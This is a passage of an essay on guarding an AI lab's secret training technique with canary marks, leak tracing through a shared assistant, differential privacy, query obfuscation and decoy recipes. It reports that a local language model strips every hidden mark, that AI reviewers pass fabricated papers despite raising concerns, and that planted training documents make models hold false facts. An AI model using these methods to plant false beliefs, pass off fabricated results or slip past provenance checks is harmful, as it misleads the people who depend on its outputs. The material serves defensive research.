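*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent measurements of a method for detecting when someone uploads a stolen document to a commercial AI service. Each document contains a hidden identifier, computed from the organisation's secret key. The service checks incoming text for identifiers before passing it to its model, and blocks any document that has one.

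The identifier was hidden in four ways. Three change characters without changing how the page looks, by using unusual kinds of space, inserting zero-width characters, or replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. In the fourth, which works only for new documents, GPT-2 writes the text and the identifier determines which of the likely next words it chooses.

| Hidden in | Copying and pasting | Ordinary clean-up by a website | Replacing all unusual characters | Rewriting by a language model |
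|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual spaces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Characters with no width | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2's choice of words | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |

The figures show how often the identifier could still be read, over 100 documents for each method. In the last column, which matters most to the laboratory, an ordinary language model running on the researchers' own computer removed every mark, including the one in the choice of words.

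Even a verbatim quotation can lose the mark if it is too short. The shorter of the two identifiers Raz and colleagues tested takes up 144 bits. Each look-alike letter carries one bit, and they estimate that 35% to 40% of the characters in English prose are suitable, so the identifier needs about 400 characters. They put it at the start of the document, so an excerpt from the middle would not contain it.

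The marks worked well in a small test against a program that sent the marked text unaltered. Raz and colleagues ran ransomware that uses a language model to choose its target files, on a computer with 288 files, two of them candidates for marking. Without the defence, the program had encrypted files and written a ransom note within about three minutes. With marked files, the AI service blocked it after 63 seconds in one run and 113 in another, before it had encrypted anything. The researchers did only one run of each kind. The defence also needs the AI service to cooperate, and a thief who runs a model on his own machine avoids it.

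A leak can be traced even after the text is paraphrased if the copies differ in their facts. If one copy of a memo gives the length of a training run as 11 days and another gives it as 13, a paraphrase that mentions the length shows which copy it came from. Rooney's story about a flooded basement would also have been recognisable in a reporter's own words. But at least one copy of the memo is then wrong, and somebody may plan next month's computer time around the wrong figure.

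The laboratory can mark copies without lying by varying which true details each one includes. One copy might mention that the run took 11 days, another that it began on a Tuesday, and a third that a cooling fault interrupted it. The laboratory can also mark a setting whose exact value matters little. If a learning rate of 0.000301 works as well as 0.0003, a team can train with 0.000301, and a copied configuration file will contain the unusual last digit. The supply of such details is limited, and a leaker can leave out a date or round a number. A recipient may also have learned the detail elsewhere, such as from a colleague who was there when the cooling failed.

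### Tracing an inference back to its compartments

Mosaic inference poses a different problem, because the woman on the schedule team didn't leak a document. The laboratory wants to know which compartments a reconstruction like hers drew on, so it can close the gap.

A lab could put a distinct, harmless detail in each compartment instead of in each person's copy. The filter team's notes would mention that grading took 11 days, the schedule team's notes would call the test data "Harbour", and the loss team would use a weight of 1.37 where 1.4 would do. If a web forum post then described the whole technique and included "Harbour" and 1.37, its author had probably seen material from the schedule and loss compartments.

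The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such a clue. Suppose someone who has read the filter team's notes has a 40% chance of mentioning the 11 days when writing up the technique, while someone who hasn't has a 1% chance of doing so. If the detail appears, the odds that the writer had access to the notes are multiplied by 40. If it doesn't, they are multiplied by 60/99, or about 0.6. The detail's absence is much weaker evidence than its presence, so the laboratory can't conclude that a compartment is secure because its detail is missing.

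Canary traps also show what someone read, but not whether it led to their conclusion. The forum author might have worked out the technique from the budget alone and mentioned "Harbour" only as an incidental detail.

The shared AI assistant is a much harder test, because it summarises and merges what it reads. This affects the marks in several ways.

The first summary removes any hidden characters and most marks in the wording, as the rewriting test by Raz and colleagues suggests. Details in the facts survive more often, but a summariser is meant to drop details that don't matter, and that includes harmless ones. If the assistant keeps one such detail in ten, the chance that the 11 days reach the final write-up falls from 40% to 4%. Finding them then multiplies the odds by only about 4, and not finding them barely changes the odds. The laboratory could make the detail important enough to keep,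 but then it has to be either part of the secret or a falsehood on which someone will act.

Exact values are more likely than prose to survive copying, because an agent that reuses a table or configuration file usually leaves the numbers unchanged. Alberta's fake voters likewise reached the online database because whoever built it copied the entries without rewriting them. So the loss team's 1.37 might well turn up in another team's code, and "Harbour" in a file path. Such marks can trace copied material through the assistant, but not the inference itself. Someone who has understood the technique can pass it on in one sentence, "show the model easy documents first and make it care more about the hard ones later", without including any detail from a compartment.

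When details do survive, they can incriminate the wrong person. Suppose the assistant summarises the week's work for all three teams and includes the 11 days. The woman on the schedule team copies that line into her own report, which now contains the filter team's mark although she has never opened that team's notes. Everyone who reads the summary becomes a suspect in the same way.

The assistant may also expose the trap, much as Tesla's lawyer did. If a conscientious assistant reads two marked copies of the same memo while helping two teams, it will point out that the copies give different lengths for the run and ask which is right, without any intention of colluding. Marking whole compartments instead of individual copies makes this less likely, because the assistant has no second version of the same document to compare.

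Inside the laboratory, a log of the documents each assistant session opened traces leaks more reliably than any mark. The log includes every document, whether or not a detail from it survives, and using it avoids blaming people for quoting a summary. The laboratory can keep this log because it controls the system that fetches documents for the assistant. If each session starts with an empty context, the log also shows which compartments that session could have combined. Marks become useful when material leaves the systems the log covers, for example when a configuration file turns up in a rival's published code or an employee pastes notes into an outside AI service.

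## Noise and altered records from privacy research

Privacy researchers alter data more heavily than a canary trap does, so that a reader can infer less from it. They add random noise to figures, swap parts of records, or hide real activity among dummy activity, all of which is called obfuscation. Unlike the decoys in a chaff scheme, the noise in a figure cannot be removed with a key.

Researchers built these methods to protect people listed in a database. Whether they can protect a training technique depends on exactly what they hide.

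### A coin toss before the answer

In *Randomized Response* (1965), the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask people embarrassing questions. He used a spinner, but textbooks now usually explain the method with coins. Suppose the AI laboratory wants to know how many of its 1,000 staff have taken notes home. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

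Someone who took notes home says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who didn't says it 25% of the time. If 300 of 1,000 people took notes home, the laboratory should expect about 225 + 175 = 400 yeses. To estimate the share who took notes home, it subtracts the 25% that the coins produce from the 40% it received, then doubles the remaining 15% to get 30%.

A single "yes" is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3 that would raise a 30% suspicion against one person to 56%. The estimate is typically off by about 3 percentage points for all 1,000 staff and by about 19 for a team of 20. The method therefore shows how common something is in a large group while hiding who did it.

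### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* credits Dwork's work with giving privacy its first rigorous mathematical definition.

Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised procedure M, which answers questions about a database, is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers:

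P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The same must hold with D and D′ exchanged. So any answer is at most e^ε times as probable with one version of the record as with the other, and epsilon (ε) therefore sets the cap on the likelihood ratio. When epsilon is 0, the answers don't depend on the record. The coin toss has a likelihood ratio of 3, so its epsilon is about 1.1.

One person can change a simple count, such as the number of people in a town who rent their homes, by at most 1. The standard method adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε.

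| Epsilon | Highest likelihood ratio | A 10% suspicion can rise to | Typical error in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 0.2 |

An error of 10 makes no practical difference to a county of 100,000 people and ruins the figure for a street of 12.

The cap holds whatever else the reader already knows, whereas a program that chooses between lying and refusing has to keep track of the reader's knowledge. But the guarantee weakens with every answer, because likelihood ratios multiply and so epsilons add up. Ten answers with an epsilon of 1 each have a total epsilon of 10. If someone answers the same question ten times, tossing the coins afresh each time, and says "yes" eight times, the two noes cancel two of the yeses and the ratio is 3^6, or 729. If the organisation accepts a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, the total epsilon grows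 more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of answers. Either way, the organisation has to set a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when readers reach it.

### Too many answers

If a laboratory dashboard adds fresh random noise of about 10% to a setting each time someone loads the page, a reader who loads it 100 times and averages the values reduces the error to about 1% (10% ÷ √100), because independent errors mostly cancel out.

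The laboratory can prevent this by generating the noise once and storing it, so that everyone sees the same wrong number. A reader can still ask many different questions whose answers overlap. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim imagined a database that holds one secret yes or no for each person, and a reader who asks how many yeses there are in one random group after another. They showed that if the database answers too many of these questions too accurately, the reader can reconstruct almost all of it.

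For 10,000 people, "too accurate" means an error well below √10,000, or 100. Suppose a candidate database is wrong about 400 people. A random group will contain about 200 of them, and although their errors partly cancel, the candidate's count will typically still differ from the true one by 10 or more. If the answers are off by only two or three, that difference rules the candidate out. Each question eliminates more bad candidates until only those very close to the truth remain.

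An organisation that wants to prevent reconstruction therefore has to give fewer answers or less accurate ones, and the US Census Bureau has tried both.

### How the 2010 census came apart

The Census Bureau publishes detailed counts for areas as small as a city block, but the law forbids it to reveal anyone's answers. According to its *Decennial Census of Population and Housing Disclosure Avoidance*, it has made small random changes to the data since the 1990 census. In 2010 it mainly used swapping, exchanging the locations of some households, especially unusual ones. It then published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person.

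Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried to reconstruct the census records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Many of them worked for the Census Bureau, and John Abowd had been its chief scientist, so they were also defending the method it had since adopted.

The simplest case was a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table showed that its only resident was white, another showed a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third showed that he was not Hispanic. No single table gave the full description, but combining them did, making this a mosaic inference that required no guessing. For larger blocks, the researchers used software that searched for a set of people who would produce all the published counts.

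Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables, each giving people different identities. Abowd and colleagues replied by calculating how much any two reconstructions could differ. With ages sorted into 38 groups, only one reconstruction was possible in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Nationwide, no alternative could differ in more than 20.1% of records. This largely answers the objection, and an attacker could do the same calculation from public data.

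The reconstructed records had no names. To attach names, an attacker would match block, sex and age against another list, such as a marketing database, and so learn each person's race and ethnicity. With commercial data from around 2010, the attack was right 41.2% of the time nationally. Assuming that everyone belonged to the most common group on their block would have been right more often, 45.9% of the time.

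The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper showed that random guessing could match the US Census Bureau's earlier results. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that such results are only the ordinary inferences that census data should allow.

Abowd and colleagues accepted the national comparison but said it missed the people at risk, those who differ from their neighbours. They looked at 3.4 million people who were the only person of their sex and age group on the block, did not belong to its most common race and ethnicity, and lived where only one reconstruction was possible. For this group, the attack was right about 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing the most common answer. This is strong evidence that swapping failed, though the 95% figure is generous because it assumes an attacker with accurate names, addresses, sexes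 and ages for everybody. Even then, the attack matched only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million. With the commercial data, it correctly identified about 560,000 people.

They then repeated the attack on 2010 data that they had protected in other ways.

| Protection | Reconstructed records that match the real answers | Attack's accuracy for people who differ from their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 92% | 95% |
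| Swapping 5% of households | 91% | 97% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 63% | 78% |
| The noise used in 2020 | 37% | 22% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | – | 20% |

Only the 2020 noise reduced the attack to the level of guessing. It did so by making most individual records wrong.

### The 2020 noise and the 2026 ban

For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau added random numbers to its counts at every level from the nation down to the block, then adjusted the results so that they added up and none was negative. The state totals that determine seats in Congress stayed exact. The total epsilon for the redistricting files, which states use to draw electoral districts, was 19.61. That allows a likelihood ratio of over 300 million, so the formal guarantee was extremely weak. The simulated attack is better evidence that the noise worked.

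Michael Wines reported in *The New York Times* in 2022 that the noise made 14 people appear to live on a Chicago block consisting entirely of a bend in the river. In the Bureau's test, only 8% of the noisy records matched a real one in blocks with fewer than ten people, compared with about three quarters in blocks of 1,000 or more. The errors cancel out as blocks combine into districts, so the noise has little effect on studies of cities or states, but it can remove most of the information needed to study a hamlet or a small minority.

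*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023) was the first independent comparison of the 2020 system with swapping. It found that the 2020 system was about as accurate as swapping, with errors generally no larger than the census's other errors, except in places with few people. Some critics had therefore been comparing the new system with an older one that was not much better. The raw counts, before the Bureau's adjustments, were too noisy to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. Swapping had attracted fewer complaints partly because users tended to treat the published figures as the truth, according to *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025). That study found that swapping also biased results, apparently in the opposite direction to the 2020 noise.

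In June 2026 the Trump administration banned both. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, forbids adding noise to any statistical product. The preferred method is coarsening, which means giving less detail, for example by rounding or grouping ages. As a last resort the agencies may withhold a figure. A Commerce spokesperson quoted in MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not respond to a request for examples. Abowd said the ban would reduce the detail in the redistricting data so much that most mapmakers would probably find it unusable.

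Coarsening keeps every published figure true and lets users see what is missing. But the 2010 attack worked on tables of grouped people, so grouping protects people only if the Bureau publishes far fewer tables or much broader ones. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report officials' warning that the last redistricting file without noise was for 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block-level figures only in some areas.

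The change has already made researchers wait for data. The Bureau published the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, at the end of October, six weeks late. In November, TPM's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reported that the next batch, normally due in December, had no release date. Officials had conceded at a statistics conference in August that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data, according to TPM's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

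Plans for 2030 are unsettled. The Bureau had planned to use noise again, but has marked its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* as out of date. It will release trial data for public comment in mid-2027, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). TPM's *The Census Bureau's Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* reports that the Bureau also plans to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, which would remove the details that the simulated attack inferred. A new administration could revoke the order before the census.

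### False searches

The census noise changes an answer, whereas dummy activity leaves the real activity unchanged and surrounds it with false activity, as chaff does. Unlike chaff, dummy activity hides what someone is interested in rather than which document is real.

In 2006 Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends false queries to search engines in the background so that the companies can't build an accurate profile of the user. It took many of its search terms from news feeds. Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena tested it in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010), using real queries from search logs that AOL had released. They trained standard classifiers on a short history of each user's searches. The classifiers identified about half of the real queries and rarely classified a false one as real. Half of a user's queries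 is enough to build a profile, because people return to the same interests.

Newer proposals apply the same idea to questions sent to commercial language models. In ConfusionPrompt, by Peihua Mai and colleagues (2024), a program on the user's computer splits a question into smaller ones and sends them along with invented questions. The service answers them all, and the program assembles the final answer from the replies to the real questions. *Confidential Prompting* (2024), by In Gim, Caihua Li and Lin Zhong, includes a method that replaces the sensitive details in a prompt with substitutes to which a language model assigns a similar probability, so that the false versions don't stand out as TrackMeNot's fake searches did.

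The AI laboratory could use such methods to protect its research agents' web searches, the channel through which the second model in *MosaicLeaks* recovered private facts. Better wording solves only part of the problem, because research goes on for months. Suppose that each day an agent searches for its real topic and 19 false ones picked at random from a list of 1,000. On average, only 0.4 false topics will appear on both of the first two days, and by the third day the real topic will almost certainly be the only one that has appeared every day. This is the same averaging problem as with the noisy dashboard, and the remedy is again to choose the false topics once and keep them.

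The false topics then have to develop as research does, with follow-up questions that depend on earlier results. The laboratory must therefore run 19 imaginary research projects and pay for twenty times as many searches. The false topics must also interest a rival as much as the real one.

### A technique is a general pattern

Differential privacy hides the difference that one person's record makes to the results, but it lets general patterns through by design, since a census that hid them would be useless. Abowd and colleagues illustrate this with Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of people said in 2020 that they were white. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can guess that she is white and almost certainly be right. This does not breach her confidentiality, because the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the form.

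The laboratory uses the same difficulty schedule in every training run, so the schedule is a general pattern, like the make-up of the county, and each run is like Jane Doe.

Suppose a dashboard lists 200 runs of similar size, 100 from before the laboratory adopted the technique and 100 from after. The technique cuts the normal computing bill for a run from 100 units to 67. To hide this, the laboratory adds random noise of about 30 units to every bill. Nobody can tell what any particular run cost, but the average of each hundred is off by only about 3 units and the difference between the averages by about 4, so a saving of 33 stands out. Even with nine runs of each kind, the error in the difference would be only about 14 units.

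Differential privacy leads to the same conclusion. The epsilon for a group of records is the epsilon for one record multiplied by the size of the group. If each run has an epsilon of 0.1, which is strong protection, the hundred runs that used the technique have a combined epsilon of 10, which allows a likelihood ratio of up to about 22,000. The laboratory could treat all hundred runs as a single record and add enough noise to hide their combined effect, but then the dashboard would no longer show the laboratory's own researchers whether the technique worked.

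Altering the labels works no better. The laboratory could apply a kind of randomised response to the grades, keeping the true grade for half the documents and giving the rest a random grade from 1 to 5. Documents with a true grade of 5 would then have an average label of 4, and those with a true grade of 1 an average label of 2. After reading a few dozen documents with each label, the woman on the schedule team would still see that higher numbers went with harder documents. The change would also give 40% of the documents the wrong grade, so the model would be trained on them at the wrong time.

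Other clues, such as the folder name "ladder" and the missing paragraph of the training report, aren't numbers, so random noise doesn't hide them.

### Exact values read a few times

Noise can protect the details of a technique when the details matter and people seldom see them. Suppose the schedule introduces the grade-5 documents after 62% of training, and starting at 55% or 70% would lose half the saving. If a report shows this figure with an error of about 10%, a reader learns only that the right moment is probably between 56% and 68%. A thief who already knows the general idea would have to find the exact point with his own training runs.

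Adding noise protects a setting only while a thief has few readings of it. If four reports show the setting, each with its own noise, their average is off by about 3 percentage points. If the dashboard adds fresh noise for each of 100 runs that used the same setting, the average is off by only about 0.6, which is close enough to reveal the secret. The laboratory should therefore generate one error for each setting and reuse it everywhere, including in any figure that readers could use to calculate the setting. If the technique works equally well anywhere from 55% to 70%, the noise doesn't help, because a rough value is as useful to the thief as the exact one.

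The laboratory can avoid deceiving anyone by labelling the figures as approximate and saying how large the errors are, so that a colleague who reads 58% knows not to rely on the last digit. Rounding to "about 60%" would serve much the same purpose without a random number, and readers can't undo it by averaging repeated reports. But they can combine ranges. If one report gives "between 60% and 70%" and another "between 55% and 65%", the answer must be between 60% and 65%. The census attack narrowed down people's ages in the same way, by combining tables that grouped ages differently.

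The program that trains the model needs the real 62%. The laboratory has to keep that number in a file that few people can open, and add noise to it or round it in the reports everyone else reads.

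## Telling false from true by reading alone

Suppose a thief copies the laboratory's shared drive, which holds the true recipe and 31 decoys, and gives everything to the strongest AI model he can rent. He has no computing power to test the recipes, so the model has to judge them by reading alone.

A sceptic about decoys would expect the model to find the true recipe anyway. It would notice contradictions within a document, compare each document with the rest of the drive and with public sources, and use its knowledge of machine learning to judge which recipe would probably work. Because likelihood ratios multiply, even weak clues from these checks would soon identify the true recipe.

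### How fast clues add up

At the start, the odds on the true recipe are 1 to 31, a probability of about 3%. If the model finds a clue that favours the true recipe over each decoy by two to one, the odds double to 2 to 31. Five independent clues of this strength raise the odds to 32 to 31, and ten raise them to 1,024 to 31.

| Clues that each favour the truth two to one | Probability of the true recipe among 31 decoys | Among 1,023 decoys |
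|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 51% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 97% |

Writing 33 times as many decoys costs the reader only five more clues.

The table assumes that every clue points the right way, so it understates how many clues a reader needs. Suppose instead that each clue is a check that the true recipe passes two times in three and a decoy passes one time in three. A pass doubles a recipe's odds and a failure halves them. After 15 checks, the true recipe will typically have passed ten and failed five, so its odds will have doubled five times on net. The reader therefore needs about 15 checks to reach even odds, three times as many as in the table.

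The clues must also be independent, so an invoice that copies its figure from the budget doesn't count as a second one.

### Contradictions inside a document

Invented results are hard to make consistent. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had GPT-4o write 976 papers on language processing with tables of results but no experiments behind them, and compared these with 1,012 recent papers by people. Their detector uses a small language model to measure how predictable a table's headings and row labels are, and how predictable its digits are. In the fabricated tables, the headings looked conventional but the digits were odd for a table of that kind. They were also too tidy, with more repeated values and more columns that rose or fell steadily.

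When Huang and colleagues set their detector to flag about 5% of genuine papers, it caught 93% of GPT-4o's fabrications. The same detector caught only 22% of 197 papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2. At that rate, a flag raises the odds that a paper is fabricated about fourfold, which is worth two of the clues in the table above. Against GPT-4o, a flag was worth about four clues.

A thief would probably do worse than the detector, which learned from hundreds of papers that its makers knew to be fake, because the thief will not have a labelled set of the laboratory's decoys. The laboratory could also fill its decoys with figures from real training runs. Spotting fakes also depends on more than reasoning skill. The best version of the detector used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to judge what was predictable, and Huang and colleagues suggest that newer models trained to follow instructions can smooth over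 inconsistencies. Three doctoral students who judged 50 of the tables by eye did only moderately better than chance.

AI reviewers have also missed fabrications in whole papers. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote research papers without running any experiments, using tricks such as claiming extraordinary gains or hiding a gap in a proof. Three OpenAI models then reviewed each paper. The researchers set the pass mark so that the reviewers would accept a little under a third of real submissions, about the same rate as a leading conference. The reviewers accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary gains, and 82% under a slightly lower pass mark.

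The reviewers sometimes raised concerns about a paper and passed it anyway. The model that raised concerns most often, o3, still gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had concerns about, depending on the trick. Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication in a set of 50 real and 50 invented papers. The best of them, o3, flagged 82% of the invented papers but also 45% of the real ones. An invented paper was therefore about 1.8 times as likely to be flagged as a real one, close to the two-to-one clue in the arithmetic. The other two models did little or no better than guessing.

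These reviewers are old by the standards of late 2026, and each saw only one paper at a time and could not look anything up. A current model with access to the whole drive ought to do better.

### Comparing sources

R. V. Jones, a keen practical joker who headed scientific intelligence at Britain's Air Ministry during the Second World War, observed that a counterfeit is much easier to detect when the victim can examine it through several channels at once. Telephone hoaxes are easy to pull off because the victim has only a voice to judge by.

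A decoy on the shared drive has to agree with the budget, the code, the folder names and less obvious records such as the access log. A thief who copied that log can see which recipe the training team opens every morning. He can also check the decoy against sources outside the drive, including former employees, the prices the laboratory charges for its models, and the models themselves. Qiao and colleagues found that language models are good at combining such scattered sources.

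The US Army's manual *Battlefield Deception* (1988) lists Jones's observation among its maxims, with the qualification that the enemy is more likely to believe a deception when the deceiver controls more of the enemy's sources. Before the Normandy landings, German intelligence received reports from several agents in Britain that supported one another and pointed to an attack near Calais. As far as historians know, MI5 controlled every German agent in the country, so these reports all came from the same source.

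A thief who has only the shared drive may be unable to tell false files from true ones. Thirty files that agree deserve little more weight than one if the same assistant wrote them all in an afternoon. The thief has to ask how many separate people or systems produced the evidence, and how many of them the laboratory could have instructed. The laboratory can't instruct a rival's other sources, such as an engineer who has changed jobs.

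### Knowing what is likely to work

A reader who knows the field can reject a recipe because it would probably fail. According to James Risen, this is how the engineer in Operation Merlin came to suspect the drawings he was meant to deliver.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing research ideas from conference papers had performed better, without seeing the results. GPT-4.1 was right about 51% of the time when it could search earlier papers, and 77% after further training on 6,000 older pairs. At least one idea in every test pair dated from after the model's training data ended, so the model could not simply have remembered the answer.

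They also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the trained system on 29. The best expert on each topic would have got 27, so a larger sample is needed to confirm the system's lead over people. Mathematically complicated ideas that didn't work often misled the experts.

The system was right in 21 of 33 comparisons that involved unpublished ideas, the closest thing in this work to a laboratory's secrets. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

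Untrained models do better than guessing, although Wen and colleagues described them as no better. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as right only if the model chose the better idea both times. Random answers would score 25% under this rule, as Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) note in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. In their own test, on 869 pairs from public leaderboards, GPT-5 scored 61% without special training, and a much smaller model scored 77% after it. On newer benchmarks from other fields, GPT-5 scored 46%, and the trained small models scored between 29% and 49%. These lower scores matter for judging a secret technique, which is likely to lie outside what a model has seen before.

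Current models have some of this skill without extra training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 changes that AI models had proposed to solutions for eight data-science competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models read the task, the code, the current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score before seeing any result.

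Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 76%. Being right 82% of the time favours the truth by about 4.6 to one, more than two of the clues in the table do. Opus 5.5 also predicted better when it saw the code and a sample of the data than when it saw only a description of the idea, so a detailed decoy gives a strong reader more to judge.

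The size of a change was harder to predict. Forecasts by Opus 5.5 accounted for about half of the variation in the results, from 94% in one competition to 39% in another. For GPT-6 Astra, the lowest figure was 2%. These competitions are also much smaller than the training of a language model, where an idea can stop working as the model grows.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. Any careful forecaster with incomplete information hedges like this, but it causes errors here because a technique is worth hiding when its effect is unusually large. A model that hedges this way might find a real recipe that cuts the computing bill by a third less credible than a decoy that claims 5%. The reviewers studied by Jiang and colleagues instead favoured spectacular results, so a defender can't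 assume that one kind of claim will mislead every model.

Models are also getting better at deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight unpublished research problems. Participants described experiments, and a separate AI system wrote and ran the code, so programming skill played little part. On average, Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with 2.3 times less computing, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The equivalent figure for the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The models saw each result before designing the next experiment, so the test does not show how well they would judge a recipe from reading it alone, but it does suggest that their sense of what is worth trying is improving quickly.

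### Using what the reader already believes

A reader's knowledge can also help the deceiver. In 1862 the Confederate general John Magruder held Yorktown, Virginia, against a much larger Union army. He marched the same troops past the Union lines again and again, and the Union commander, George McClellan, who already believed he was outnumbered, stopped and prepared a siege. The Army manual gives the name Magruder's principle to the lesson that it is easier to keep an enemy in a belief he already holds than to change his mind.

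Suppose most AI researchers would expect a large saving on training to come from removing low-quality data. A thief's model might initially rate this explanation six times as likely as a schedule based on difficulty. A decoy describing the grades as measures of quality would then have an advantage equal to nearly three clues that each favour it two to one, before the model has read anything else on the drive.

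The laboratory can also rent the model that the thief will use. It could write 300 decoys, have the model rate how likely each is to work, and keep the 31 with the highest ratings. The model's ratings would then not help the thief tell those decoys from the true recipe, and might steer him away from it.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a procedure to keep analysts from settling on what they expected to find. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he told them to list every reasonable explanation before weighing any, then compare the evidence with all of them in a grid. The analyst looks for evidence that contradicts an explanation and favours whichever one has the least against it. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however striking it looks.

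Here is such a grid for the meaning of the grades, after the laboratory has planted a memo saying that they measure copyright risk:

| Evidence | Difficulty, and the memo is false | Copyright risk, and the memo is true | Topic, and the memo is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A language model reads every document | Fits | Fits | Against: a cheap program could sort by topic |
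| The weight on grade-5 errors rises during training | Fits | Against | Against |
| The legal team's register lists no grade-5 documents | Fits | Against | Fits |

Once the reader admits that the memo may be false, it no longer separates the explanations, and the remaining rows favour difficulty.

The grid can't help a reader who never thought of the true explanation, because that explanation has no column. There is also little evidence that the grid makes people better analysts. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use Heuer's method or not. Those who had learned the method skipped some of its steps, and the study found mixed evidence that it reduced bias and some sign that it increased errors. A language model would be less likely to skip a step, but nobody seems to have tested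 the method with one on planted documents.

A reader who suspects deception everywhere can also reject true information. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964. Some CIA officers believed that the KGB had sent him to mislead them, and the agency held him in isolation for about three years before accepting that he was genuine. Their theory was hard to disprove because even the best evidence in his favour could be part of the plot. Decoys may likewise lead a thief who knows about them to reject real secrets, as Gus Weiss expected flawed technology to do to the Soviets.

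### Falsehoods that nothing contradicts

How well a model resists a falsehood depends partly on how the falsehood reached it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in a language model, one at a time. Some were believable, such as an invented decision by a professional golfer, and others were absurd, such as a law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They either put each fact in the instructions the model reads before a conversation or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true.

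The model used most of the false facts in its work, whether they came from its instructions or from training. The researchers then told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, and in another test they had a second model argue with it for four rounds. The model usually gave up the false facts from its instructions but kept most of those from training, except the more absurd ones.

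Longer reasoning had little effect on the false facts learned in training. In one example, a reasoning model had learned from false documents that cakes bake at 450°F. Its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F and compared the two temperatures, but its answer was 450°F.

A thief's model reads the laboratory's decoys in its context, so it is in the same position as the model that gave way. But that model already knew the right temperature for a cake, whereas the thief's model has no memory of the laboratory's secret to compare with a decoy. The laboratory's shared assistant could be worse off if its owners train it on the whole drive, decoys included, because more reasoning may not correct what it learned from them.

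Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of the falsehoods inside a smaller model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell false from true. It recognised most of the false ones, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, which nothing in that data contradicted, and three of the five believable ones about earlier events. Its successes may have come partly from style, since the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

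### Decoys drawn from the same source as the truth

The sceptic's argument fails completely if the process that writes the decoys is exactly as likely as real research to produce any given document. Every clue in the text then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the true recipe's probability stays at 1 in 32 after a hundred clues, however skilled the reader.

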